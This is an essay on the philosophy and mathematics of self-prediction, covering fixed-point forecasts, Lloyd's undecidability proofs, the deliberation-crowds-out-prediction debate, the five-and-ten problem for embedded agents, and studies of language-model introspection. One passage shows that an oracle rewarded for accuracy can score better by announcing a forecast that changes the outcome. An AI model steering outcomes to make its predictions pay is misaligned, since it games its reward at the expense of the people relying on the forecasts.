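An agent's reaction to a prediction doesn't always make the prediction false. Rummens and Cuypers write the general condition for a correct prediction as P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f describes how the agent reacts to it. No value of P satisfies this condition for a contrapredictive agent with two options, who always does the opposite of what was predicted. A fatalist who always does what was predicted makes every prediction true.

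A prediction that stays true after the agent has learned of it and reacted is a fixed point. In 1954, Herbert Simon's paper on election polls and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* gave a general argument for when fixed points exist. The latter used a model of a market in which suppliers react to a predicted price. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) summarises their shared argument. Let R(P) be the outcome when a forecaster announces P. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and the outcome stays within fixed limits, then at least one forecast satisfies P = R(P).

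When the forecast is a single percentage, a graph shows why it can be correct even if announcing it changes the outcome. A curve plots the resulting figure on the vertical axis against the announced figure, from 0% to 100%, on the horizontal axis. A forecast is correct where the two figures are equal, which is on the diagonal. The curve can't begin below 0% or end above 100%, so it begins on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities.

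For example, suppose the student dislikes being taken for granted, and that if her roommate announces a probability p that she will vote, she votes with probability 0.9 − 0.8p.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

A correct announcement has to satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. Any other announcement is wrong. If the roommate announces 90%, the student's chance of voting drops to 18%. If the roommate then announces 18%, the chance rises to about 76%, and announcing 76% lowers it to about 30%. Each announcement misses 50% by 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the announcements approach 50% if the student keeps reacting in the same way. If the student's chance changed by more than the announcement did, these corrections would move the forecast further from 50%.

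Although 50% is the correct forecast, it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the student will vote.

Scriven claimed that a contrapredictive agent can falsify predictions about probabilities just as easily. If the predictor says the agent will do something r% of the time, the agent can do it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule fails when the prediction is 50%, because the agent then does it 50% of the time, as predicted. To falsify every prediction, the agent's probability of acting must jump at some point as the predicted probability increases. For instance, the agent could always vote when told 50% or less, and never vote when told more.

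Jumps of this kind can occur in elections. In one of Scriven's examples, some supporters abandon a candidate when they hear that he will win. Suppose 55% of voters support him, and 10% of all voters would abandon him in this way. He gets 45% if a poll puts him above 50%, and 55% if it puts him at 50% or below, so no poll can be right. If only 3% of voters would abandon him, a poll that predicted 52% would be correct.

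Simon's critics also objected to his use of continuous quantities. In a letter to Times Higher Education titled *In short*, Barrow (1998) argued that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things such as choices. The objection is correct for a yes-or-no forecast of a single choice, because nothing lies between the two answers. It matters less for a large electorate, where one vote changes the result only slightly. If the voters' response changes gradually with the forecast, some forecast will be nearly right even if none is exactly right. One person's probability of voting can also vary continuously, as in the student's case, even though she can only vote or not vote.

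Palacio-Vera notes that even when a correct forecast exists, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster can find it only by knowing the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that each level of belief has its own correct forecast. The roommate could calculate 50% only because she knew the formula. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

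An announced prediction can also be easier to get right than a secret one. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and gives bank runs as an example. If savers withdraw their money only when they expect others to, a trusted forecaster can be right whether they announce that there will be a run or that there won't. A forecaster who keeps the prediction secret has to guess what the savers already expect of each other.

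*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* uses the same condition for an AI oracle, a system that makes predictions for people. In its model, the oracle's beliefs about the world are a function f of its prediction p, and a fixed point is a prediction for which f(p) = p. Rewarding such a system for accuracy does not guarantee that it will announce a fixed point. Suppose that announcing p makes an event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.6p, so that the only correct announcement is 25%, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty for announcing 25% is 0.1875. Announcing 0% is wrong, because the event will still happen 10% of the time, but the average penalty is only 0.10, because the lower probability makes the event easier to predict.

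### A decider that no program can predict

Keeping a prediction secret prevents the agent from reacting to it, unless the agent can work it out for itself. But the prediction still has to be calculated, and in *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses the theory of computation to show that no single method can calculate such predictions for every agent.

Lloyd considers "deciders", which take in a problem and answer yes or no by steps that a computer could simulate. He numbers every decider and every problem, and writes decider d's answer to problem k as d(k), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some deciders never reach an answer on some problems. A decider can also receive a decider's number as its problem, even its own.

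Lloyd's first result extends Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. The argument assumes that a perfect predictor exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program f can predict every decider on every problem. For any d and k it finishes and gives the right result: 1, 0, or F if the decider never answers.
2. Use f to build a new decider, g. When g receives a number k, it runs f(k,k), which predicts what decider k does when given its own number. If the prediction is 1, g answers 0. If the prediction is 0 or F, g answers 1.
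3. Since g is a decider too, it has a number. Give g that number as its problem.
4. If f predicts that g will answer 1, g answers 0. If f predicts 0 or F, g answers 1. So f is wrong about g, whatever it predicts, and a program that is right about every decider can't exist.

An invented table with four deciders shows how the construction works.

| Decider | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
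|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **F** | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bold entries are each decider's answer to the problem with its own number. g's answers differ from decider 1's on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2, and so on. If the table listed every decider, g would differ from all of them. But if f existed, g would be a decider and would have to be in the table.

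This resembles Scriven's version of the paradox. Nobody tells g what f has predicted, but g finds out by running f and then does something else. Victor Gijsbers has argued that undecidability of this kind lies behind every example of the paradox of predictability. Rummens replied that some examples are decidable, and the box with two lights seems to support him, since anyone who knows which prediction the box has received can say which light will flash. The box's predictor fails because it has to reveal its answer to the box, whereas f can't be right about every decider even if it keeps its predictions private.

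### Decisions with a deadline

Turing's proof allows a decider unlimited time and memory, which no person or computer has. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input must stop or begin repeating itself within 2³⁰⁰ steps, so a decider could in principle tell whether the computer will ever stop. But 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To get a more realistic result, Lloyd gives deciders a time limit.

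The limit is T steps, where T can grow with the length of the decider's description and the length of the problem. If a decider has not answered within T steps, its silence counts as no. In Lloyd's example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight. The student's silence also counts as no, because she hasn't voted if she is still undecided when the polls close.

With a deadline, every decision becomes computable. A predictor can run the decider for T steps and see what it does. But this takes at least as long as the decision itself. Lloyd asks whether some general method could always finish within T steps, and shows that none can. The argument, which he takes from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, again turns on a decider that reverses the prediction:

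1. Suppose that f(d,k) correctly predicts what any decider d answers to any problem k before the deadline, and always takes no more than T steps itself.
2. Define g(k) = NOT f(k,k). Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so Lloyd treats g as also finishing within T steps.
3. Since g meets the deadline, it is one of the deciders that f must predict. When g receives its own number, f(g,g) must equal g(g).
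4. But by definition g(g) = NOT f(g,g). An answer can't equal its own opposite, so f can't always finish within T steps.

In the table, the F becomes a 0 because that decider did not finish by its deadline, and g's answers stay the same. But g now exists, as a slower decider. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than about the square of T. If T is 1,000, that is on the order of a million steps.

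Lloyd then applies both arguments to deciders that can answer questions about themselves. He gives a decider a second input, which can describe another decider or itself, and asks what the described decider would decide. With unlimited time, the decider must sometimes fail to answer, and with a deadline, it can't always answer in the time the decision itself would take. He concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than simply being yourself.

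### How far these results reach

Lloyd's proofs rule out a method that works for every possible decider, but they don't show that any particular decider is hard to predict. A thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold, and anyone who can read its setting and a thermometer can predict it. Lloyd writes that uncomputability "doesn't mean that all decisions are unpredictable". There is no general procedure for sorting the predictable decisions from the rest, but simple cases like the thermostat can be predicted without one.

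The decider g is also unusual in that it runs the predictor on its own description and reverses the result. Neither the student deciding whether to vote nor a program that sorts post does this. Some natural decisions may be hard to predict for other reasons, such as needing a long calculation with no shortcut, but showing this would take a separate argument.

Lloyd's proof shows only that any general method of predicting decisions must *sometimes* take longer than the decider does. It doesn't support his further claim that predicting our decisions takes, "on average", at least as much computational effort as we put into them. An average would also depend on which deciders and problems come up and how often, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, if a committee debates every application for three hours and then approves 99% of them, someone who always predicts approval will be right 99%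 of the time with almost no work.

Lloyd gives his own counterexample. For years he and his wife went to lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew from his past orders what he would choose, without having to simulate his deliberation. He could have used the same record to predict his lunch before opening the menu.

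The proofs don't set a minimum rate of error either. Lloyd notes that the halting argument also applies to predictors that are allowed some mistakes. Every algorithm must fail some fraction of the time, but better algorithms can fail less and less often. A predictor can also answer "I don't know" when it runs out of time. These results can't explain why the students in Epley and Dunning's class overpredicted their own voting, because a limit of this kind doesn't imply a bias in either direction.

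The time limit is measured in steps rather than seconds, so an outsider with a faster computer can still finish first. If the computer takes ten steps to simulate each of the decider's steps but runs a thousand times as fast, it will finish in a hundredth of the time. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works and reaches the decision first. People already commonly predict a language model's answer by running a copy of the model in advance, though sampling can make the copy's answer differ.

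Such an outsider must also keep the prediction from the agent, at least if the agent would react to it. Scriven's agent could work out the hidden prediction by repeating the calculation, but it would need the outsider's information and enough computing power to finish before it had to act. The student has neither, so a roommate with a fast enough simulation could correctly predict on Thursday what she will do on Tuesday and keep the prediction in a sealed envelope.

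## Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

The roommate's sealed forecast works because the student has no part in it. But if the student stands outside the polling station on Tuesday evening, still undecided, and tries to forecast her own vote, she is trying to predict a choice while making it. Some philosophers think she can't rationally do both at once, and researchers who design idealised artificial agents have run into a related problem.

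### Deciding and predicting

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) turns Anscombe's distinction between estimates and intentions into two questions a player can ask before a match. She can ask whether she will lose, which she could also ask about any other player, or whether to lose, which only she can settle. If she decides to throw the match, she can know that she will lose without estimating her chances. Philosophers call this practical knowledge, as opposed to predictive knowledge, which rests on evidence.

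In 1958 Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that a person can't predict his own voluntary acts with certainty. They wrote that if he claims to do so from past experience, he implies that those acts will be to some degree involuntary.

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* gives an example of why it can seem wrong to predict your own choice. A friend has come into a large sum of money, and you ask what he will do with it. He says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be excellent, but he seems wrong to speculate about his own conduct as if it weren't his to decide.

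White allows that people can sometimes predict their own choices. A woman who usually ends up saying something cruel when she phones her mother has a good reason to send an email instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić would call her prediction "epistemic evasion", since she uses evidence to settle something that is up to her. White replies that the woman can still accept responsibility for what she would say. She only admits that deciding now to be kind might not last through the call.

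He does object to using a prediction as an excuse. In another of his examples, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He reveals a friend's secret now, when it will make him popular, reasoning that he would have let it out eventually. Pierre uses his prediction to profit from his weakness, unlike the daughter, who is trying to limit the damage hers does.

Hieronymi goes further and argues that someone can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. An obvious objection is that a person who is certain she will take a job, because she sees how good the reasons are, has in effect already decided. So Hieronymi describes someone who is undecided about adopting a child, but becomes confident that she will because her best friend is confident of it and she trusts her friend's judgement. She still has to decide, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes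 round to adopting, she doesn't need to forget the forecast, and will probably just think that her friend knows her well.

This seems to be a counterexample to Hampshire and Hart. The woman predicts a voluntary act from evidence, and her confidence doesn't suggest that the act is outside her control. But she still has to make the decision, however confident she is.

### Should an agent assign probabilities to its options?

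The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this thesis. In the weak version, an agent choosing among several options doesn't give any of them a probability of zero or one. In the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended, the agent gives them no probabilities at all. On this view, a student standing outside a polling station and deciding whether to vote shouldn't think "I'll probably vote", or even "it's fifty-fifty".

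Levi applied the thesis only to the choice an agent is making now. He allowed people to assign probabilities to their own later choices, just as they do to other people's. A student who hasn't started deliberating on Thursday can therefore predict how they will vote on Tuesday.

Spohn and Levi both argued from a common way of measuring probabilities. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate is 90/200, so she gives rain a probability of 45%. For small bets, this rate should stay the same whatever the size of the prize.

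Spohn pointed out that bets on one's own choices don't behave like this. Suppose that staying at home is worth $4 more to the student than voting, and that somebody offers her one of two bets:

| Price of the bet | Prize if she votes | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she votes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Buys the bet and votes |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | Refuses the bet and stays at home |

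The first bet more than makes up for the $4 she loses by voting, and the second doesn't. Both bets have the same rate, so she must be deciding only by her net gain, not by the rate. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for voting, and therefore no probability for it.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose the student prefers voting. If someone offers her a bet that pays $15 if she votes, she can buy it for $14.99, vote, and gain a cent. The same is true of any price up to $15, so her betting rate for voting is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will vote. By the weak thesis, staying at home is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent would have only rational options, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing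 to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the student has a probability for voting.

### Replies to the betting argument

Rabinowicz objects that the student may not be sure she will vote after buying the bet. If she has doubts, she would be risking $14.99 to win a cent. So she may be willing to both buy the bet and vote without being willing to buy the bet on its own. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow lorry who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve.

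Levi answers that this changes the example, because the student is now choosing among four combinations, such as buying the bet and voting, or refusing it and staying at home. If a combination really is an option for her, she can't doubt that she will carry it out once she has chosen it. The reply is fair, but it means the price she will pay for the bet reflects her control over the result, not how likely she thought it was.

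Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rate for her options, but he denies that she therefore has no probabilities for them. Hájek makes the same point in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he pictures himself pounding the pillow at 5 a.m. The bet would change the confidence it is supposed to measure, but that doesn't mean he had no confidence beforehand. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) examines such interference as a general problem for the betting account.

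Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the student's choice. She commits to a bet at a stated price without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. The bet gives her no motive to vote, because she could end up on either side. Suppose she thinks she has a 70% chance of voting and the bet pays $10 if she votes. At a price of $7, she breaks even on average whether she buys or sells. At $6, she gains $1 on average if she buys but loses $1 if she sells. If she judges the commitment by whichever side is worse for her, she will accept only $7, which reveals her 70%. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant of what the other party wants, so the method has little practical use. But it does show that the probability a person assigns to their own option can affect their bets.

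### Are such probabilities any use?

Spohn also argued, more simply, that a person chooses the option she likes best, however probable it is, so the probabilities she assigns to her options play no part in her choice. Levi agrees, and says that an agent who assigns them has acquired a "useless epiphenomenon" but isn't incoherent.

White thinks this is right about the choice itself. Someone lying in bed who thinks "I'll probably stay here" has learned nothing that counts for or against getting up. If she took that prediction as a reason to get up, and then got up, her reason would be false.

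The probabilities an agent assigns to its own options may still help it to deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by paying less attention to options it is unlikely to take. The probabilities also matter when the agent's choice is evidence about the world. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will go to and is waiting there. The more he leans towards one city, the more likely Death is to be there, so the other city looks better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of its own acts in this way until they settle. If the two cities are otherwise alike, the probabilities settle at a fixed point of 50% each.

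Hájek adds that banning these probabilities has odd consequences. A diner who gives herself an even chance of ordering red wine would have to give up that estimate as soon as she started reading the wine list, although she had learned nothing new. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't assign a probability to her worrying either.

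He also questions Levi's assumption that a rational agent must be certain she will choose rationally. Even if she were certain, she might need time to work out which option is rational, and she wouldn't need to deliberate if she saw the answer at once.

Some defenders of the thesis, such as Huw Price, argue that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that her past choices are evidence, and he follows the philosopher James Joyce in arguing that her will provides more. If she starts to lean towards the red wine, she may notice this before anyone else can. She would then have privileged access to her inclination, but only once it has formed.

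Yang Liu and Huw Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words, since the thesis holds in a model that defines probabilities by what an agent does but fails in a trivial extension of that model. They seem right about the betting argument. Levi and Spohn are right if probability means a betting rate, but if it means strength of belief, the student can have a probability for her own choice. Either way, as White points out, she can't sensibly treat the forecast of her current choice as a reason for making it.

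### The five-and-ten problem

Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives Levi's and Spohn's rules from a general ban on circular choices, modelled on principles that Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can study its own program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe how an artificial agent of this kind, without such a ban, can go wrong even in a very simple choice.

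The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation. The program spends a long time looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking 5 yields more than taking 10, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. One would expect it to take 10, but it can reason its way to 5:

1. Let S be the statement "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0."
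2. Suppose that the agent finds a proof of S. Its program then makes it take 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "If S is provable, then S is true."
5. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes 5.

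The agent has made no logical error. S is true because the agent never takes the $10 note. For the same reason, it is also true that taking 10 would yield 10. The agent can prove this too, but its program acts only on proofs that favour 5. The failure therefore depends on the program's design. It also depends on self-knowledge, because an agent that couldn't read its own program couldn't take the second step.

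A person would avoid the trap by asking what would happen if she took the $10 note, even if she were sure that she wouldn't. It is hard to build an artificial agent that can reason this way. Its program determines its choice, so asking what would follow from a different choice is a little like asking what would follow if 7 were even.

Probabilities alone don't solve the problem. A common way to judge an option is to calculate the probability of each result given that the agent takes it:

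P(result | option) = P(result and option) / P(option)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10 note, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the agent has no estimate of what the note is worth. An agent that uses this formula must assign probabilities to its own options, contrary to the strong thesis, but none of them can be zero, which is the weak thesis.

### Remedies and what they cost

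One way to keep every option possible is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent ever proves that it won't take an option, it takes that option at once. Since the agent knows that taking 10 yields 10, a proof of S would let it prove that it won't take 10, and the rule would then make it take 10. So S can't be provable, as long as the agent's proofs are reliable and it searches long enough for proofs about its own choice. The rule makes the agent contrapredictive towards its own proofs. The drawback is that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do.

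The agent could instead act at random now and then. If it picks a note at random 1% of the time and otherwise takes the 10, it ends up with the 5 in 0.5% of cases, which costs it 2.5 cents on average. Every option then has a probability above zero, so the agent can learn what each one yields. The loss is small with banknotes, but if the agent runs a power station, a single random act might be a disaster.

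An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from its random acts. In a version of Demski's "troll bridge" problem, a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, but not when it crosses on purpose. The agent crosses only at random, sees the bridge explode every time, and concludes that it should never cross.

Other remedies give the agent a better way of reasoning about programs like itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same device. When the true probability is exactly the one in the question, the device may answer at random. If a program queries whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1 and then does the opposite of the answer, the device says yes half the time, so the program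 outputs 1 half the time. Agents with such a device can reason about themselves and about rivals as powerful as they are. But no computer can implement the device exactly. The agents also judge an act by treating it as an input to a model of the world, as if their choice came from outside that world.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, introduced a method, also called logical induction, that gives mathematical statements probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them, much as a betting market would, and improves them over time. It can run on a computer, though far too slowly to be useful. An agent can use it to hold reasonable probabilities about its own program's output. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and they barely cover options the agent rarely takes. If the agent never takes 10, the market can misprice "if I take 10, I get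 0" forever, because nobody loses money on it, so such agents still need something like random acts.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and plans for the highest expected reward. No computer could simulate AIXI itself, so the environments it considers never contain it. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. It learns to predict its own future acts and picks the present act that would be best if it went on to behave as predicted. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI, though it is just as impossible to build. Its design happens to fit Levi's distinction, since it predicts its later choices but chooses the current one by comparing values.

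More recent work treats the agent as part of the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study ideal agents that are uncertain about themselves and predict their own actions together with their observations. Such agents can treat their own choices as evidence about how similar agents will choose, which can lead them to cooperate where ordinary agents wouldn't. However, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together still fails in several of the ways AIXI's critics had described.

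These results are about idealised designs. A language model doesn't choose by searching for proofs about its own program, so the five-and-ten problem isn't evidence that current assistants make this mistake.

### Predictions that change behaviour

A self-prediction can affect what people do even when they haven't proved it. In an experiment by Sherman (1980, *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*), a caller asked people whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if asked, and 48% predicted that they would. A few days later, a different caller made the real request, and 31% of the group agreed. Only 4% agreed among people who had not made a prediction.

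People's predictions were off by 44 percentage points from how they would have behaved if nobody had asked them to predict, but by only 17 points from what they then did. Making the prediction had changed their behavior enough to remove more than half of the error.

Some participants may have answered the question by considering whether to help and forming an intention. Others may have wanted to stay consistent with their answer, or the question may just have reminded them that they approve of charity. Sherman's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

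Later researchers found much smaller effects. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people about their intentions or predictions, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise have done something, an effect of this size raises the figure to about 60%. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) included questions about behaviour more generally and found 0.14, or about 56%, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomised trials on health behaviours and found 0.09, or about 54%. Sherman's charity result was exceptional, at roughly 1.2 on the same scale. With an average effect this small, it is less surprising that one study found higher turnout after people predicted whether they would vote and another found no significant change.

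For most behaviours, asking people to predict what they will do probably changes the outcome by a few percentage points, usually towards what people approve of. Fine-tuning a language model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. If a researcher compares people's predictions only with what those same people later do, the predictions will look slightly more accurate than they were. To measure the full error, she also needs a group that she never asks for predictions.

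## Can a language model know something about itself that an outsider cannot?

Privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider with the same information lacks, is easier to look for in a language model than in a person. Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it. With a model, a researcher can largely avoid this problem by asking for the prediction in one conversation and putting the real question in another, because the model carries no memory between them. She can also use a second model as the outsider, giving it the same information and asking it for the same prediction.

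Some researchers look for such self-knowledge by asking a model to predict its answer to a single prompt. Others ask the model to report an inner state, or how it weighs different considerations, and compare the report with measurements.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to imagine receiving a prompt, such as a request to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and to give the second letter of the answer they would write. A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". They asked for a property of the answer rather than the whole answer because a model could give the whole answer by ignoring the instruction to imagine and just completing the phrase. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or pick the option that makes more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

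Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task not in the examples. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model learned to predict itself only from the examples, the other models should have predicted it equally well.

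| Model to predict | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Accuracy of a trained outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points lower |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, so a difference in ability can't explain both gaps. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't help much, and its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. Even the models trained on their own behavior were wrong about themselves roughly half the time.

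Models trained to predict their own behaviour also learned something about how likely each answer was. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model should predict "a" with 70% probability. On questions like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training to predict another model only cut the error to 21.3. The training examples showed only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they contained no information about these frequencies. Llama improved less on other properties.

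A further experiment tested whether the trained models were just repeating facts they had learned about themselves. The researchers took the GPT-4o model already trained in self-prediction and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts, but the new training included no examples of predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model repeating old facts would have kept predicting the old answers.

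Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Within one forward pass, earlier stages of the network would work out "Fuji", and later stages would pick out the "u". The student does something similar when she pictures walking to the polling station on election day, but the model would run its simulation on the same machinery that produces the real answer.

Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and GPT-4o did no better than the guessing rule at predicting the third word of its answer. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, which a model can hardly simulate in one. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Success at predicting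 the second letter of an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how often it will refuse or cheat across many situations.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because the two models differ in training and design. A fairer comparison would use an outsider that closely resembles Llama, like an identical twin. If a student could predict her twin's vote as well as her own, her success would show that she understands people very like herself, but not that she has access to her own mind in particular.

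Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and did not fine-tune any of them. Some of the models were nearly identical, with the same design but different random starting weights.

In the first experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. They measured which sentence a model preferred in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the network gives to the two sentences:

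direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences was better English, and recorded how strongly it favoured each reply. They then correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match its twin's.

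They found no such advantage. Both measures usually identified the right sentence, but on the harder pairs they agreed only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25 even within a single model. A model's replies fitted a near twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were, replies fitted the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

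One weakness of this test is that a question about good English isn't really a question about oneself. The probability of a sentence depends partly on how common its words are, so even a model that could read its own probabilities perfectly might have good reason to ignore them when judging grammar. Binder and colleagues, by contrast, asked explicitly about the model's own answer. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Binder's models did poorly before training as well, and Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might show an advantage.

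Still, the critics are right that Binder's main comparison doesn't include a model nearly identical to the one being predicted. The closest test used a retrained GPT-4o, which predicted its current behaviour better than its behaviour before the retraining. This is some evidence that the model's predictions drew on its current way of answering, and not just on what models like it tend to do. The result was similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5.

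### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that newer models have an advantage even without fine-tuning. They tested models from several companies on four tasks, again without letting them reason in writing when they made predictions:

- predicting a particular word, such as the second, in their answer to a question
- predicting what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
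- recognising which of several similar questions had produced a given answer of theirs
- guessing a secret word from clues they had written in another conversation.

On average, models did better on their own outputs than other models did. If there were no real advantage, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The clue task did little to separate the models, because nearly all of them scored above 90%. The outsiders were also quite different from the models they were compared with, so Song's objection about similarity applies too. A model might recognise its own clues simply because it associates words the same way as the model that wrote them.

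Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They had each model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They also asked it for an immediate answer, without reasoning, and for a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the prediction was much closer to the eventual conclusion than the immediate answer was. They conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they carry it out.

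That conclusion is too strong, because a model could get a better score just by becoming less confident. The researchers measured the distance between two forecasts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises confidence in the wrong option. If the eventual probability of option A is 60% and a forecast gives it a probability q, the distance is

0.6 × ln(0.6/q) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − q))

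An immediate answer of 95% has a distance of about 0.56, compared with only 0.02 for a forecast of 50%. Asking a model to imagine careful reasoning may just make its probabilities less extreme. To show that the prediction reflects self-knowledge, researchers would need to compare it with a flat 50%, or with the model's prediction of what a careful reasoner in general would conclude.

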